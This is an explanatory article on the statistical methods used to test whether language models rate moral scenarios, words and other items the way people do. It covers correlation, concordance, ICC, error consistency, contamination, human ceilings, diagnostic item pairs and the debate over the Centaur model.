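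The same study found that the newer models' ratings were, overall, neither higher nor lower than people's. That is an improvement, but it doesn't rule out stretching. The stretched model in the table is off by 1.5 points on average, yet it has no overall bias because its excessive praise and excessive blame cancel out. The study also found that the absolute gap from people's ratings was reliably above zero for every model. Some gap is normal even between groups of people, though. When the researchers randomly split the human sample in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. GPT-5's squared error corresponds to a miss of about one point. The comparison is rough because squaring gives extra weight to large misses, but GPT-5 still seems to be further from people than a second sample of people would be.

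### High correlations with different distributions

Moral judgment isn't the only subject in which order and amount come apart. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, had four models rate 695 words that English-speaking children learn early. The ratings covered 21 qualities, including concreteness, how strongly a word suggests babies and how easily the human body can interact with the thing it names. For each quality they computed a rank correlation with human ratings, and then compared the overall distributions of the 695 ratings with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

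JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If people split evenly between 1 and 7 and a model always answers 4, the divergence is 1 even though both means are 4.

For bodily interaction, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of .83 with people's and a divergence of .39. The model put the words in much the same order as people did but spread them differently along the scale. Across the 21 qualities, however, higher correlations generally went with smaller divergences, so researchers who report only one of the two won't always be misled, but they can't know in advance which qualities are the exceptions.

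A high overall correlation can also hide poor agreement within a group of items, because a clear difference between two large groups can make r high by itself. GPT-4o's concreteness ratings agreed closely with people's overall, largely because both rated words like "ball" far above words like "because". But among small grammatical words, people rated "more" and "in" as more concrete than "of" and "because", whereas the model rated nearly all such words as very abstract.

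The choice of ratings may also affect the results of further research. People's ratings of how strongly words suggest babies correlated at −.29 with the age at which children learn the words, meaning that children tend to learn the more babyish words earlier. With GPT-4o's ratings, the correlation was −.52. Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that the model's correlation might be stronger because the human ratings contain more noise, but a researcher who swapped one set for the other would still report a very different effect.

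### When the choice of scale changes the result

Researchers usually choose a scale by habit, then report one figure for agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six test sets and included judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, how acceptable an action is and how good a chatbot's reply is. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range of numbers differed.

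To measure agreement, Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which like the concordance coefficient falls when one rater's scores are higher or more spread out than the other's. They compared two columns of numbers, the average human rating and the average model rating for each of n items. In that case the formula is:

ICC = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + MSE + (2/n)(MSR − MSE)]

MSI measures how much the items differ from one another, MSR measures how much the two columns differ overall, and MSE measures the remaining variation. The stretched ratings in the earlier example have an r of 1 but an ICC of .84.

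| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | .853 | .805 | .840 |
| Similarity of sentences | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| Moral choices | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| Quality of chatbot replies | .517 | .570 | .470 |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but a different scale did best for sentence similarity and a third did best for chatbot replies. With 25 items in each set and only graduate students as raters, these rankings could easily change in another study. The more secure result is that agreement between the same people and models on the same items changed by several hundredths or more when only the numbers on the scale changed. Two studies that report agreement of .85 and .80 may therefore differ only in their scales.

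The models' ratings were not always consistent across scales. When Li and colleagues converted each model's ratings on the three scales to a common range, the average ICC between them was .958 for moral choices but .740 for chatbot replies. For Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six models, it was .479 on the replies. The figures for replies would be close to 1 if changing the scale changed only the units of a model's ratings. The scale seems to matter most when the question is vague. That may be why the different layouts made so little difference to Brousse and Radpour's results, since "even" and "only" contrast strongly.

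The chatbot replies also show why a small mean gap isn't enough. The average gap between people's and models' ratings was slightly smaller for the replies (8.5% of the 0–5 scale) than for sentence similarity (10.2%), but the ICC was far lower for the replies. If people rate nearly every reply around 4, a model can stay close to them by also answering around 4, even if it can't tell a good reply from a slightly worse one.

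### Disagreement that the format creates

So far, the missing information has mostly made models look more like people than they are, but it can also make a model look less like people than it is. In the simplest case, a model agrees with people about everything but reads 1 as "strongly agree" while they read it as "strongly disagree". If both use the scale evenly, the correlation is −1, and a careless researcher would report total disagreement.

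In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether a model misunderstands a phrase or has trouble with the rating scale. Ross and colleagues gave people and models 798 combinations of an adjective and a noun and asked, for example, whether a "homemade cat" is still a cat. The five possible answers ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the older models, often answered "unsure", while the newer Llama 3 70B used that answer less than people did. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Asking models to accept or reject plain statements instead might not help, because some models handle the word "not" badly.

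Models also tend to give much the same rating each time. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier studies which asked models directly for numbers got far narrower distributions than people produce. In the paper's own method, the model answers in its own words, and software derives a rating by comparing the meaning of the answer with that of a reference statement for each point on the scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested a version of this method and found that the variance of the ratings shrank about fourfold when language models did the rating instead. The shrinkage was about the same whether a model rated its own texts or another model's. Some of the narrowness therefore arises when a model converts text into a number, and the texts may vary more than the numbers do.

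The conversion software makes mistakes too. In a test on 69 cases from eight subject areas, it gave exactly the right rating 33% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. Reference statements in everyday language did better than those in survey jargon by 29 percentage points. Switching to this method therefore replaces one source of error with another, though possibly a smaller one.

Sometimes a correlation is missing for a reason unrelated to disagreement between the model and people. If a model gives every item the same rating, r can't be calculated because its formula divides by zero. Hagihara and Miyazawa had to leave out the taste ratings of grammatical words because the models rated them all alike. Those identical ratings seem reasonable, since words like "of" and "because" have nothing to do with taste.

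A similar problem affects tests that don't use numerical ratings. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test in which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should contain. Three leading models covered 68–72% of the philosophers' points when they wrote free analyses. They covered 84–89% when Zhu and Lazar gave them the same task as the philosophers, writing checklists. Writing a long list of considerations is easier than weighing them, as Zhu and Lazar accept, so the higher figure is better evidence of what the models know than of how they would decide.

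### What better measures can repair

Researchers can avoid many of these problems with little extra work. If they report the mean difference between model and human ratings and a concordance coefficient alongside r, readers can see whether the model's ratings are shifted or stretched. Publishing all the answers to each item would also show whether an average of 4 reflects general agreement or a split between high and low ratings.

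Brousse and Radpour argue that asking a model the same question hundreds of times does not produce a distribution comparable to one from hundreds of people, because the model's answers vary only by noise around a single judgment, whereas people differ because they interpret the question differently. When Brousse and Radpour raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its answers, the ratings hardly changed.

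In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues asked the models directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely people's answers would vary. Both methods generally came closer to the human distributions than asking the same question 500 times. The best wording depended on the model. GPT-5 estimated the shares well, while Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when asked for a mean and a standard deviation. Estimating the spread of opinion didn't make the predictions accurate for individuals. In a second dataset, on family values in 32 countries, the researchers gave a Llama model real participants' age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and its predictions correlated with those participants' answers at only .28.

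A model that estimates that 30% of people will choose 1 is making a forecast, as a pollster does, so an accurate distribution is only weak evidence that the model forms opinions as people do. Ross and colleagues' experiment suggests that a method can match people's answers better while bearing less resemblance to how people reach them. They suspected that people disagree about whether a fake crowd is a crowd because some imagine paid actors and others imagine dummies. To imitate this, they had Llama 3 write 12 short stories about each phrase and then answer the question once for each story. They compared the results with a simpler method, which used the probabilities the model gave to the five answers without any story. The stories helped with a few phrases, such as "homemade cat", where Llama 3 wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, but overall the distributions were reasonably close to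 people's for 61% of the phrases with the stories and 75% without them. The stories may have been too alike, but a researcher who chose between the methods by fit alone would have picked the one less like the human process.

Better statistics cannot solve this problem, because they are all calculated from the ratings. On the six matched acts, Judges A and B have a mean gap of 0, a concordance coefficient of 1 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0, although they use different information. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for real models. The leading models matched the majority's moral verdict in about 88% of cases but differed from people in the reasons they chose for it.

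## Ruling out agreement from chance, easy items and memorised answers

A model can agree with people because of luck, because the items are so easy that almost any method would get them right, or because it has already seen the answers. Researchers can control for each of these, and can also estimate the human ceiling, the most agreement that the human data allow.

### Chance agreement

Two good spellers will agree on most words in a spelling test even if neither makes the same mistakes as the other. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge got each item right, so it shows whether two judges tend to fail on the same items. If two judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both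 be wrong on this share of the items:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two independent judges who are each 95% accurate therefore agree on 90.5% of items (0.9025 both right + 0.0025 both wrong). Suppose two judges with that accuracy agree on 95% of 1,000 items. κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about .47. Each judge made 50 mistakes, and they shared 25 of them, whereas two or three would be expected by chance.

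Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks on altered pictures. People tended to find the same pictures hard, and the networks resembled one another even more closely. But consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, so the networks were probably not recognising these objects as people do. High consistency would have been less conclusive, because different procedures can produce the same result. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps.

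*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to read κ when two judges are equally accurate. A κ of .47 is what we would see if one judge copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 47% of items and answered independently on the rest. If the judges differ in accuracy, κ has a lower maximum. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and a model 95%. Even if the person makes every mistake the model makes, they still differ on 20% of items, and κ is only (0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725), or .27. This limit matters more as models become more accurate than people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

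Klein and colleagues also showed that κ is noisy. With 400 items, its 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2, so they recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%. When they re-analysed an earlier comparison of 52 networks, they confirmed that people resemble one another more than the networks resemble people, but every network's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

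In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used error consistency to compare 45 newer vision models with ten people at naming objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four matched the average κ between pairs of people, .489. Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are different properties. That is probably right, but part of the gap may come from the limit that Klein and colleagues describe. The people named about 72% of the silhouettes correctly, so a model that named 90% could reach a κ of at most about .44 against them. The test also had only 80 silhouettes.

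Some language tasks have right answers too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used short problems about cause and effect, and found that people and models tended to make mistakes on similar versions of them. But no rating from 1 to 7 is the correct answer to how wrong it is to steal a parking space. A researcher could count the majority's rating as correct, but then anyone marked as mistaken would only have an unusual opinion.

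When ratings have no right answers, a researcher can estimate chance agreement by randomly shuffling one judge's ratings across items and recomputing the correlation, a thousand times or more. *SCRIBE* (2026) used the same approach to check whether human raters agreed with one another. Their average ratings had reliabilities of .72 to .84, while 95% of the shuffled versions stayed below .13. With hundreds of items, chance is almost never a plausible explanation for a correlation of .95.

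### Easy items and crude cues

It takes little moral reasoning to see that murder is worse than yelling at a server. If the items range from atrocities to acts of kindness, any method that can tell good from bad will produce a high correlation with human ratings.

Suppose a simple program scores each act by counting pleasant and unpleasant words in its description. In this invented example, human and model ratings correlate at .95, human ratings and the word count at .96, and model ratings and the word count at .97. A partial correlation measures how closely people and the model still agree once the researcher removes whatever the word count can predict. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the human ratings from the word count and keeps the errors, does the same for the model's ratings, and then correlates the two sets of errors. The formula gives the same result directly, with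 h for human, m for model and c for the cue:

r(hm without c) = (r_hm − r_hc × r_mc) / √[(1 − r_hc²)(1 − r_mc²)]

The numerator is .95 − (.96 × .97), or .0188, and the denominator is about .068, so the partial correlation is about .28. Most of the agreement came from something a word counter could also detect. The word counter matches people slightly better than the model does.

When the original correlations are this high, small changes in them can greatly change the partial correlation. It would be .13 if the human–model correlation were .94 instead of .95, and .42 if it were .96. Controlling for the cue can also hide a real similarity. If people rate acts by a quick feeling of good or bad, a model that relies on the same cue shares their strategy.

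Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that some models confuse different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about acts from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = .05). The moral ratings from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, correlated with people's at .98, but they also correlated with its own grammar ratings at .40. Another open model, Qwen2.5 7B, rated grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

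The closed models in the study didn't confuse morality with grammar, but several rated objects as less valuable when they appeared in sentences about harmful acts. Cho and colleagues found that positive or negative sentiment couldn't explain this link between morality and price, so the cue seems to be subtler than a count of pleasant words. You couldn't tell from Gemma's moral correlation of .98 that moral goodness was affecting its judgments of grammar.

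Emotion can act as a cue too. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding a positive emotion to a scenario generally made models rate an act as more acceptable, and adding a negative one had the opposite effect. People's responses were more varied. Remorse raised acceptability for both people and models although it is unpleasant, so the models weren't relying only on whether an emotion was positive.

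Researchers can also compare a model with simple baseline predictors, such as word length or a count of unpleasant words. If a baseline matches people at .93, a model's score of .95 is much less impressive. Researchers also need a proper baseline for guessing. In one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, people and models chose the odd one out of three objects. Always choosing the same position matched people's choice 39% of the time, rather than the expected 33%, and several small models scored about 39% because they almost always chose the same position.

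A simple baseline sometimes predicts human responses better than a language model does. In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) asked four language models to estimate how long people take to start reading a word aloud. The models' estimates accounted for 10–15% of the variation in the human times, while a regression with four predictors (word length, word frequency, spelling regularity and first sound) accounted for 34%. The comparison favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the human times, but it shows that the models' estimates missed patterns that simple measures could capture.

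### Memorised answers

Many questionnaires and word ratings have been online for years, so a model's training text may contain the items, the average human ratings or both. Researchers call this data contamination. A model that has stored the averages can reproduce them without judging the items. Conde and colleagues point out that if a model has trained on concreteness ratings for "table" and "freedom", reproducing those ratings doesn't show that it can rate words whose ratings it hasn't seen.

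Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model to reproduce a questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires and found signs that they had memorised both the items and the scoring. The signs were stronger for the most widely used questionnaires, such as a 44-item personality test, and generally stronger in larger models. A model might produce roughly the right question from what it is meant to measure, without having memorised it, so the researchers compared the models' versions with a plain definition of the trait. Even if a model has memorised a questionnaire, it may not have memorised how people answered it, such as their average score.

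Using new items makes it less likely that the model has memorised the answers. Researchers can write their own, reword familiar ones or use ratings published after the model's training cutoff, although Conde and colleagues warn that outsiders can't always verify that date.

Kello and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether models recall published word ratings or generalise from their knowledge of language. In the first, four models rated 390 words on 11 qualities, such as concreteness and humour, ten times each. The prompts invited decimals because the published averages had them, but the models mostly answered in whole or half numbers. Only the average of their ten answers came close to the human average, with about half of the correlations above .9 for the more advanced models. The models also matched people less well on qualities that people disagreed about more. Models with only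 a vague memory of the published averages might also give round numbers, so the rounding alone is weak evidence against recall.

The second experiment is more persuasive. The models rated how strongly words involve vision or the mouth, first in the word lists from the original human study and then in new lists that grouped words with similar ratings. The new lists raised the average correlation from .35 to .61 for vision and from .46 to .59 for the mouth. If the models were recalling published ratings, the new lists shouldn't have helped, and the original lists might have prompted better recall.

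The third experiment tested the models on reading times. Psychologists have published reading times for decades, so if the models had relied on recall, they should have matched these times at least as well as they matched the ratings, but they did worse. The models gave word length two to three times as much weight as it has in human reading times, and gave almost none to a word's first sound, which affects how quickly a microphone picks up the speaker's voice.

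These results make simple recall an unlikely explanation for most of the agreement, though Kello and colleagues accept that published data may have contributed in ways they didn't detect. The third experiment also shows that models can generalise differently from people. The models seem to have treated longer words as much slower to read, which is a sensible guess from text but exaggerates the effect of length on skilled readers.

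### The human ceiling

A correlation of .70 with human ratings may be mediocre or close to the highest a model could be expected to reach, depending on how consistent the human ratings are. If a second group of people would give noticeably different averages, a model could match the first group's averages exactly only by luck.

The usual way to estimate the ceiling is split-half reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look, shows the steps. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two groups, averages each item's ratings within each group and correlates the two sets of averages. The researcher repeats this with many random splits and averages the results. Each half contains only half the raters, so its averages are noisier than those of the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

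reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at .80, the full group's averages have a reliability of 1.6/1.8, or about .89. The ceiling is the square root of that, about .94. We would expect this correlation from a model that gave every item its true average, free of sampling noise.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) defines the ceiling differently, as the expected correlation between two full groups of people, which would be .89 in this example. That is a good estimate of how well a second group would do, but a model with no noise of its own could beat it. Readers need to know which ceiling the researchers used before accepting that a model has "reached the human ceiling".

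A model can match a group's average rating more closely than most individual raters do, as GPT-4 did with ambiguous words, because averaging removes most personal quirks. It can still fall far below the highest possible correlation with that average. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored people speaking a second language. A typical trained rater's scores correlated with the group's average at about .6, and two raters' scores correlated with each other at only .39, but the theoretical maximum was .99. A program with a correlation of .80 would beat the typical rater but fall well short of the maximum.

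In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated business decisions. Claude correlated with the managers' average at .715, while pairs of managers correlated with each other at an average of .158. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares a model with an average and the second compares two individuals. If the managers differed only through random noise, one manager would correlate with the average of the other 15 at about .34, and the highest expected correlation with the average of all 16 would be about .87. Claude still correlated with the average much more strongly than a typical manager would, but the difference is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

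*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reported both how well a typical rater agreed with the group and the theoretical maximum. The researchers asked 304 people and 16 models how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person as having features such as a chiselled jawline. For women and non-binary people, many models did about as well as a typical rater or better. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged .67 across the three groups. The researchers then trained a small open model on some of the human ratings, and it reached .76 on the rest, so Claude's score probably wasn't the limit.

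Outperforming individual raters can be a weak test. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the group average more closely than 29 of 36 participants did, but only about as closely as the average of two randomly chosen participants did.

### What a model that passes has shown

Suppose a model's agreement with people is far above chance, persists when obvious cues are removed, extends to new items and comes close to the human ceiling. The model has then learned something about how people rate such items that applies beyond the examples it has seen. This is good evidence that it will predict average ratings of similar items.

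Agreement that passes these controls still doesn't tell us how the model arrives at its ratings. The model described earlier averages harm and intent, and so perfectly matches the average ratings of people who each judge by only one of them. Shuffling would rule out luck, the agreement would remain after removing the harm scores, and the model would do just as well on acts that nobody had described before. It would pass every control without sharing anyone's reasoning. A researcher could discover this only by looking at individual people's ratings of acts in which harm and intent differ.

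## Testing with items on which different strategies give different ratings

Judge A, who rated acts by harm alone, and Judge B, who rated them by intent alone, gave the same ratings until the researcher added an accident and a failed attempt. Those two acts were diagnostic items, which are test items on which different strategies give different ratings. A few diagnostic items can reveal more about a model's strategy than hundreds of items on which every plausible strategy gives the same rating.

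### How to build a diagnostic pair

To design diagnostic items, a researcher needs at least two strategies that could explain why a model's ratings closely match people's. When the items describe everyday acts, the model may respond to what each sentence means or to how much the wording resembles sentences that people praise or condemn in its training text. Either strategy would lead the model to rate "She took money out of her neighbour's purse" as wrong, so its rating of that sentence doesn't show which one it uses.

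The researcher then works out what rating each strategy would produce if the sentence changed. "She put money into her neighbour's purse" turns a theft into a gift but keeps most of the words. A judge who goes by meaning will rate it much higher than the original, while one who goes by wording will rate it about the same. The paraphrase "She stole cash from the handbag of the woman next door" keeps nearly the same meaning, so only the judge who goes by wording has a reason to change the rating.

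| Change to the sentence | Judge who goes by meaning | Judge who goes by wording |
|---|---|---|
| New meaning, nearly the same words | Large change | Little change |
| Same meaning, new words | Little change | Possibly a large change |

Tests work best with both paraphrases and pairs of sentences that differ in meaning. A model that gave every sentence the same rating would do well on the paraphrases, and a model that answered at random would often change its rating when the meaning changed.

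The researcher compares how far the ratings move, as well as where they end up:

difference in change = (model's new rating − model's old rating) − (people's new average − people's old average)

Suppose people rate the theft −3 and the gift 2, a change of 5. One model rates them −4 and 1, and another rates both −3. The second model matches people exactly on the theft, while the first is a point too harsh on both acts. But the first model's rating also changes by 5, so the difference between its change and people's is 0. For the second model, the difference is −5. Subtracting removes constant harshness but not every quirk in how a model uses the scale. A model that spreads its ratings over a wider range than people do will also show larger changes, and a model that already gives an act the lowest possible rating can't go any lower.

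A small edit can also change something the researcher didn't intend. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to rewrite dilemmas from an online forum, changing details such as the narrator's point of view while keeping the central conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and both judged that every version kept the conflict, but only 94% passed all the checks, which also covered unintended changes and unnatural wording.

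### Thirty rewritten moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues applied this method to the study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated with people's at .95. They suspected that the model had done well because its training text contained many sentences like the test scenarios. If so, the model should do worse on sentences that look similar to the scenarios but differ in meaning.

They took 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a revised version of each, sometimes changing a single letter. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the revised scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, with the same instructions and a few rated examples, and the researchers averaged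 ten answers to each query. The four models included Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which was built from it.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, revised items | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

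People's average ratings for the original and revised items correlated at .54, so someone who memorised the original averages and repeated them for the revised items would also reach .54. GPT-4o-mini did about as well, GPT-3.5 did worse, and Llama and Centaur did only somewhat better.

In one pair, the original act was working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated it 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", people's average fell to −1.35, while the model's rating barely changed, at 3.81.

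Another pair involved setting traps to kill stray cats, which people rated −2.78 and GPT-4o-mini rated −3.96. When rats replaced the cats, people's average rose to 1.24 and the model's to −1.59. The model still rated the act as wrong, but its rating rose more than half as much as people's, so some revisions did affect its ratings. Over all 30 pairs, however, the published averages imply that its ratings moved by about 0.12 points for each point that people's moved.

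Llama and Centaur were the two models most like people, so Schröder and colleagues tested them further. For each scenario, they plotted the rating of the revised version against the rating of the original. If a model reacts to the revisions as people do, one straight line should fit the human and model points about as well as two separate lines. Chow's test compares the squared errors that remain in each case:

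F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (N − 4)]

E₁ is the total squared error around the single line, E₂ is the total around the two separate lines, and N is the number of points, here 60. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It was for both Llama (F = 5.47, p = .007) and Centaur (F = 6.36, p = .003). These values mean that separate lines reduced the squared error by about 16% for Llama and 19% for Centaur. The test compares only the overall trends, so a model that followed people's trend but changed its ratings of the wrong scenarios could still pass.

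### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the revised items are strange. In one, a man blocks his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and in another, someone closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". A model may treat an odd word as a typing error and rate a corrected version of the sentence. Its rating could then differ from people's only because it read the item differently. Schröder and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling both people and models that surprising words "are not errors", but a model might not follow that instruction. Asking it to restate each act before rating it would help to show whether it had read "shave" or "shame".

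Typing errors are a poor explanation for the more ordinary revisions, though, because there is nothing strange about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners. In another pair, the original item describes someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the revision changes the purchase to food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

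People also disagreed more about the revised items. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged about 1.6 points for the originals and 2.2 for the revised versions. This makes the average a worse description of any one person's ratings, but it hardly affects the correlations, because well over a hundred people rated each version. A model that gave the true averages as its ratings could still have reached a correlation of about .99.

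The choice of items probably explains part of the fall in correlation. People's average ratings for the originals were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a rater who could answer only "good" or "bad" would have correlated with them at about .99. The averages for the revised items were closer together, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But this effect is small. A model whose errors had a standard deviation of half a point would correlate with people at about .99 on the originals and .93 on the revised items, which is still far above the four models' correlations.

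A more serious weakness is that all 30 revisions moved people's average towards the middle of the scale or past it. A rater who gave milder ratings to any unusual sentence would have moved in the right direction every time, without working out what the sentences meant. This might explain some of Llama and Centaur's better results. A stronger set would include revisions that make good acts better and bad acts worse.

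The two versions of the items correlated at .54 for people, .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur, but neither model's correlation differed significantly from people's after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 30 pairs, a comparison can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that Llama and Centaur reacted to the revisions as people did. All four models' agreement with people did fall significantly.

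### Tests on newer models

The four models were old by 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current ones. The closest evidence comes from studies that use other kinds of change.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave 22 models scenarios in which they could follow or break a moral rule. In the basic versions, 19 leaned towards following it, and newer models generally did so more strongly. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, most models shifted towards breaking the rule. Recent models therefore do respond to some changes in a scenario, but a consistent shift doesn't by itself show that a model weighs the new details as people would.

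Models can also overreact. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects in the large study of experiments where it predicted most of the variation in effect sizes, so the researchers had to scale its predictions down. The paper also describes a study in which some models came close to human response distributions when researchers designed the prompts carefully. The results from 30 moral scenarios therefore don't show that language models always underreact.

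Diagnostic items can also be about probability. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills used questions on which people often break the rules of probability. For example, people sometimes judge that a day with both rain and wind is more likely than a day with rain, which is impossible because every day with both is also a day with rain. Correct calculation never produces this mistake, so checking for it helps to distinguish correct calculation from the ways people usually estimate probabilities. GPT-5's judgments followed a different pattern from people's.

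### Altered stories and reworded questions

Tests of theory of mind have used the same approach. In a typical story, a tin labelled "tea" contains buttons, and Maya, who has never opened it, reads the label. The model is asked what Maya thinks is inside, and the right answer is "tea". A model could give this answer by working out what Maya knows, or by having learned that the answer in such stories is usually the word on the label.

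If the tin is made of clear glass, Maya can see the buttons, so the two strategies give different answers. Schröder and colleagues cite research in which models ignored changes of this kind and gave absurd answers. This is good evidence that the models weren't using the strategy people use, but it doesn't show exactly what went wrong. A model might understand that beliefs depend on what people see, yet fail to infer that Maya can see through glass. To find out, a researcher could ask the model what is visible from outside the tin.

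The opposite kind of pair keeps the choice the same and changes the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a 2025 study in PNAS that compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of collective action. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a later experiment, the researchers reversed the wording of the questions and found that most models leaned towards answering "no", while people did not.

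Suppose a family has to decide whether to keep a relative on life support. A consistent adviser who says "yes" to "Should they continue?" must say "no" to "Should they stop?" An adviser who says "no" to both recommends stopping when asked the first question and continuing when asked the second. Comparing the adviser's ratings with human ratings on only one version of the question would not reveal this inconsistency.

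In the revised moral scenarios, models changed their answers too little when the meaning changed, while models in the PNAS study changed their advice when only the form of the question changed. One would expect both results if models depend on wording more than people do, although the studies used different models and tasks.

### The dispute over Centaur

Most of these studies tested models not trained specifically to behave like research participants. Centaur is a harder case for sceptics because Binz, Akata and colleagues trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). In one common type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between two virtual slot machines and try to learn which pays better.

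Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they gave the model a transcript of everything the participant had seen and done so far, then recorded the probability it gave to what the participant did next. They summarised these probabilities with the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(choice)

T is the number of choices, and a lower score means better prediction. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models, which are small mathematical models of how people make decisions in a particular task. These scores mean that the models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

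The researchers also tested Centaur on tasks they had changed themselves. Centaur was trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people's choices well when the same task involved magic carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model). It also did well on a version of the slot-machine game with three machines instead of two. These tests make it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments.

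In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue that Centaur had not faced severe enough tests. Their best-known example is its perfect recall of 256 digits. Strings of five digits would not have distinguished a person with a limited memory from a machine that copies its input, because both would repeat them correctly. Cathleen O'Grady reports in a Science news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), that Bowers's team could also prompt Centaur to give reaction times of one millisecond.

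Binz and colleagues say Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". A digit-span test is easy to write in words, so the result refutes that claim, even though few researchers would use Centaur to measure memory span. The result is weaker evidence about how Centaur predicts choices between slot machines, where a short memory may matter less.

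#### Does Centaur use the task?

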